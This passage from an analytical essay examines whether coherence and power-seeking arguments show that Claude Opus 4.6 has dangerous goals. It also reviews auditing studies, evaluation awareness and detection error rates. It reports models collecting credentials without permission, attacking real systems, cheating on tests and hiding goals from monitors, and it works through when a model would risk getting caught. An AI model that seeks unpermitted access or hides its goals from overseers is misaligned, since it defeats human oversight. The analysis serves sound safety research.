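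0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41 per cent,

and the critic still has to show that the goal is dangerous. A selection theorem about world models would not be a much better starting point. It would replace the first two steps with a result about what the model knows and leave the other four as they are.

If a step fails, the critic can no longer use this argument, but Anthropic still needs separate evidence for its claim, because a model can violate the axioms and still be disposed to disable its monitoring.

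### Why consistency does not show what a goal is for

The axioms do not limit what an agent can prefer. Reversing every preference of a coherent agent with utility function u gives another coherent agent, with utility function −u. A test that checks only whether choices are coherent will therefore give the same score to a model that wants its monitoring left on and one that wants it turned off.

The content of a goal might matter less if nearly all goals led to the same dangerous behaviour. Many writers on AI risk argue that power is useful for almost any purpose, so an agent will tend to seek it whatever it ultimately wants. Tarsney turns this idea into theorems in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

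Tarsney considers an expected utility maximizer whose utility function over a finite set of outcomes is drawn at random. The distribution favours no outcome over any other, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. An agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about.

Suppose one option lets an agent choose from every lottery that another option does, and some more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to choose the first option. Survival is roughly such an option, because an agent that keeps running can usually do nothing, which leads to much the same results as being shut down, and can also do other things.

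A second theorem is about options that extend the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Practically every agent will choose such an option, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. For example, suppose a model can finish a task 80 per cent of the time with its present access and 90 per cent of the time with extra credentials. If it tries to get the credentials, there is a probability p that someone notices and cancels the task. A model that cares only about finishing will try whenever

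0.9 × (1 − p) > 0.8,

which means whenever p is below about 11 per cent.

This adds to the coherence argument because the goal in the example is the harmless one Anthropic attributes to Opus 4.6. A model that only wants to complete its tasks can still have a reason to collect credentials, as Opus 4.6 did in internal use. But the result depends on what else the model cares about. If it values a finished task at least a ninth less when it got credentials without permission, it won't try to get them that way even when nobody could notice.

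Real options rarely include everything that their alternatives offer, so Tarsney also tries a broader definition of power that counts how much an agent can bring about and ignores which outcomes are involved. Consider an agent with two options and three possible outcomes:

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Option 2, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
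| Option 2, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels A and B, option 1 becomes one of the two choices within option 2, so option 2 gives more power by the broader definition. But an agent that prefers A to B will take option 1, and one that prefers B to A will take option 2, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal of this kind can rank all of an agent's options. To predict an agent's choice between unranked options, we need to know something about what it wants. Tarsney thinks the results are more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

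The theorems also take the early steps of the critic's argument for granted. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility over final outcomes, and in a footnote is sceptical of the argument that optimization will produce such agents. The random utility function represents complete ignorance about an agent's goals, but a reviewer of Opus 4.6 has some evidence about them. Anthropic chose what to reward, tried to train in a particular character and observed the model's behaviour. These efforts may have failed, but a reviewer should start from the evidence about them rather than from a randomly drawn utility function.

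### Using capability against the claim

A critic can make a stronger case that Opus 4.6 has dangerous goals by adding an argument about training to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Training on long tasks penalizes wasted effort, which probably removes the most common inconsistencies and produces a system that is good at getting results. Power helps achieve most results, so a sufficiently capable model will tend to seek it. This would contradict Anthropic's claim and so count as a rebutting defeater.

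This argument doesn't establish enough, because Anthropic's claim allows for a model that pursues its assigned tasks too aggressively, and the argument doesn't show that such a model would look for chances to commit catastrophic sabotage. The theorems also don't specify how capable a model must be before any of this should begin, so the critic could apply "sufficiently capable" to any model.

Even how capable Opus 4.6 is is hard to check. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of its abilities was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers doubted that such a survey would reliably catch concerning abilities as they emerged. The argument from capability is a fair reason for a reviewer to start with a somewhat higher prior,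 but a poor reason to reject a claim about a particular model that its developer has tested.

The same argument is stronger as an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well while Anthropic could still retrain it, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 has no such goal.

I think this is the most convincing of the four uses, but a theorem contributes very little to it.

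The objection holds only if the model has a goal that extends beyond the test, some way of telling when it is being tested, and enough skill to avoid slips. None of these depends on the axioms, and researchers can measure the last two. In one evaluation, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, and the model succeeded 18 per cent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly get caught. A second evaluation tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that the behaviour would show up in deployment but never in testing. Anthropic had no confidence in that result because the evaluation had clearly failed to draw out the model's best performance.

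METR was "Uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide misaligned goals, although it agreed or mostly agreed with Anthropic's other main claims. METR noted that Anthropic had not used strong methods, such as further training, to test how well the model could conceal things. The objection therefore had some force against the February report. It fails when a critic applies it without measuring a system's ability to conceal things, because it would then discount good behaviour by every system, including ones that plainly can't plan a deception.

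### Using inconsistency or training in its favour

A developer might argue in the opposite direction, that an inconsistent model can't be dangerous. This is most plausible for slow sabotage that many separate conversations have to carry forward. Suppose a plan needs the model to make the right choice in 20 conversations, and its preferences are stable enough for it to do so 90 per cent of the time. The whole plan succeeds with probability

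0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent,

and each wrong choice might alert somebody. Anthropic makes a similar argument about ability. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident, often in the kind of work Anthropic had trained it hardest to do well. Anthropic treats this as indirect evidence that the model isn't reliable enough to keep a goal hidden through large numbers of tests.

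Errors of that kind are relevant to carrying out a plan, but inconsistent answers to survey questions are much less relevant. A model that can't decide between a kayak and a horse may still have a firm preference about whether it is monitored. Some sabotage also takes only one action, and a plan with a 12 per cent chance of success could still be a serious risk if thousands of copies of the model tried it.

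Consistency tests are also weak evidence because capable models of all sorts tend to score high. Some invented numbers show how much more a reviewer could learn from a more selective test. The reviewer starts with a 2 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous goal. The model then gets a high consistency score, which 90 per cent of models with a dangerous goal would get and 80 per cent of models without one. The updated chance is

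(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

If only 10 per cent of harmless models got a high score, the same result would give

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16 per cent.

The 90 per cent is the same in both cases, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the result is among dangerous models than among harmless ones. It is 1.125 times as common in the first case and nine times as common in the second. To get from 2 per cent to even odds, the reviewer would need 34 independent results of the first kind but only two of the second. Running the same survey 34 times wouldn't be enough, because the results would mostly repeat each other.

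A low score, for its part, reassures a developer only on the assumption that dangerous models rarely get one.

The last use is Anthropic's argument that training didn't reward dangerous goals, so Opus 4.6 probably has none. In the best version of this argument, a hidden goal is like a complicated organ. A model would need to represent the goal, recognize chances to pursue it and conceal it from testers, and that combination of abilities seems unlikely to appear by accident. Anthropic has had difficulty producing coherently misaligned models on purpose, which is consistent with this argument.

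Ordinary training already rewards the abilities a model would need for sabotage, such as planning, modelling what other people know and noticing what a grader will accept. Only the goal would have to come from somewhere else, and adding it can be a small change. METR objects that Anthropic based its argument mainly on reinforcement learning, although misalignment could also arise when a model learns from text or from examples of good answers. For example, a model could inherit misalignment from earlier models. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones.

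The check on what training rewarded also had gaps. Anthropic told METR privately that its automated scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the training environments. A basic human review suggested these were no more worrying than the rest, which reassured METR considerably. METR also thought the instructions for the scan should have been more explicit about checking what the scoring encouraged. It found the model's observed misbehaviour somewhat in tension with the claim that training gave the model no significant incentive towards dangerous goals.

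If training did not select for a dangerous goal, the model is less likely to have that goal, but it still could, because a goal that the model never acts on in training barely reduces its reward.

### What a better test would need

A useful test would look for behaviour that is common in models with a dangerous goal and rare in models without one. To find such behaviour, researchers have to say in advance which goals they are comparing and which outcomes count. In the case of Opus 4.6, they might compare three:

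| Possible goal | Does it work carefully when nobody will check? | Does it give up a passing result to switch off monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete assigned tasks | Yes | No |
| Get results that pass inspection | No | No |
| Reduce human oversight | Could do either | Yes |

These predictions can fail, unlike a utility function fitted after watching the model. Researchers should also commit to a threshold for how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with their claim. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough sense of this for its own claim. Without a threshold, a developer can describe almost any result as over-eagerness.

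The choices must also require the model to give something up, and the model must believe they have real consequences. We learn more from a model that gives up a good result to disable a monitor than from one that only says it would like less monitoring. A model's awareness of being tested first becomes a problem at this step, and it can distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it knows people are watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. The second possibility makes it hard to interpret the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed, in which models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

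Accidents like these provide evidence about real consequences that researchers couldn't responsibly create on purpose. Fortunately, they seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found the same four incidents again, but no others as severe.

A third requirement is to infer the goal from one group of situations and then predict behaviour in others that were not used to infer it and that differ in ways that matter. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes a test model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An AI investigator that only chatted with the model rarely noticed this. When the investigator had the model write messages as if it were the user, the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated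 people from different AI companies, and found the pattern in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

No test can include the situation that matters most, in which the model is not being tested. Researchers can try to make tests hard to distinguish from deployment, but models are getting better at telling them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, across six models, a probe reading a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

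This awareness does not necessarily change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether it does by adding one line to a task on which models tend to cheat. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. For its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a low rate of cheating in obvious tests would be poor evidence about how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

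*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers linked a model's internal recognition of a test to a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Mythos 5 also harmed real people during a British hacking exercise. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

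Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing the model's internal activity. They would first suppress whatever represents "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves differently. They would then alter whatever seems to represent the goal and see whether the choices that involve a sacrifice change with it. Anthropic did something like the first step for Opus 4.6, running most of its important evaluations both with and without such suppression.

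It is hard to know when suppressing test awareness has worked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and concluded that test awareness is at least three weakly related traits, since only one of 15 correlations between different measures of it was significant. Suppressing one form might therefore leave another intact. Changing a model's internal activity can also create false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their models' activity towards honesty, the models often falsely confessed to misalignment, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

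### Measuring how often the test is wrong

Researchers can't get a probability from any of this unless they know how often their methods miss a dangerous goal and how often they raise a false alarm. The best available way to find out is to train models to have a known hidden goal and ask investigators to look for it.

In a 2025 auditing study, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective related to reward hacking. The model had needed intensive further training before it stopped revealing the objective. Four teams examined it without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Anthropic cites the study in support of its assessment of Opus 4.6 because the teams used some of the same methods. It is the only exercise Anthropic cites in which the researchers had worked extensively to make the problem hard to discover.

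Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams also examined the same model, so the study can't show how much success varies from one hidden goal to another.

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to fill this second gap. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of building loopholes into reward functions. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to discourage confession, which produced 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

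| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best set of tools | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest way of training the models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest way of training the models | 22.2% |

The investigator's success depended heavily on the training method. On the hardest models, the investigator did slightly worse with most of the tools than with ordinary conversation. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles a frontier model that acquired a dangerous goal by accident. If a reviewer initially puts the chance of a dangerous goal at 2 per cent, and harmless models never raise an alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.8 per cent with a detection rate of 58 per cent, but only to about 1.6 per cent with a rate of 22.2 per cent.

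False alarms are another problem, and AuditBench doesn't measure them because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the investigator knows to look for one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first phase of the main game, they wrongly flagged all three models that weren't deliberately underperforming. The designers had given these three models distracting habits. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate error rates.

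Anthropic had more success with three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated agent correctly identified all three as saboteurs and two other models as harmless. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and correct results on only two harmless models are statistically consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 84 per cent.

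To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method misses fewer than 5 per cent of hidden goals, researchers would need to test it on at least 59 independent models and find the goal in every one. AuditBench has nearly that many models, but they all come from the same base model and share 14 behaviours between them, so they are much less varied than the same number of independent models would be.

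Even well-measured error rates could be misleading if models can tell when they are being tested. Most of these models had learned not to admit their behaviour, but many still showed it in ordinary conversation, where an investigator could see it. A model that recognized an audit and behaved perfectly until it ended would be harder to catch. Suppose only 15 per cent of dangerous models would switch off monitoring to their own disadvantage during a test, compared with 1 per cent of harmless ones. If an investigator initially thought a model had a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, seeing it switch off monitoring would raise that to about 23 per cent, but not seeing it do so would lower it only to about 1.7 per cent.

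Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by training capable models to have a hidden goal and to pursue it only when they think nobody is testing them. Investigators would then examine each model twice, once in obvious tests and once in the most realistic setting available. The gap between the two detection rates would be a lower bound on how much awareness of testing helped the models hide the goal, since some models might recognize that the realistic setting is also a test.
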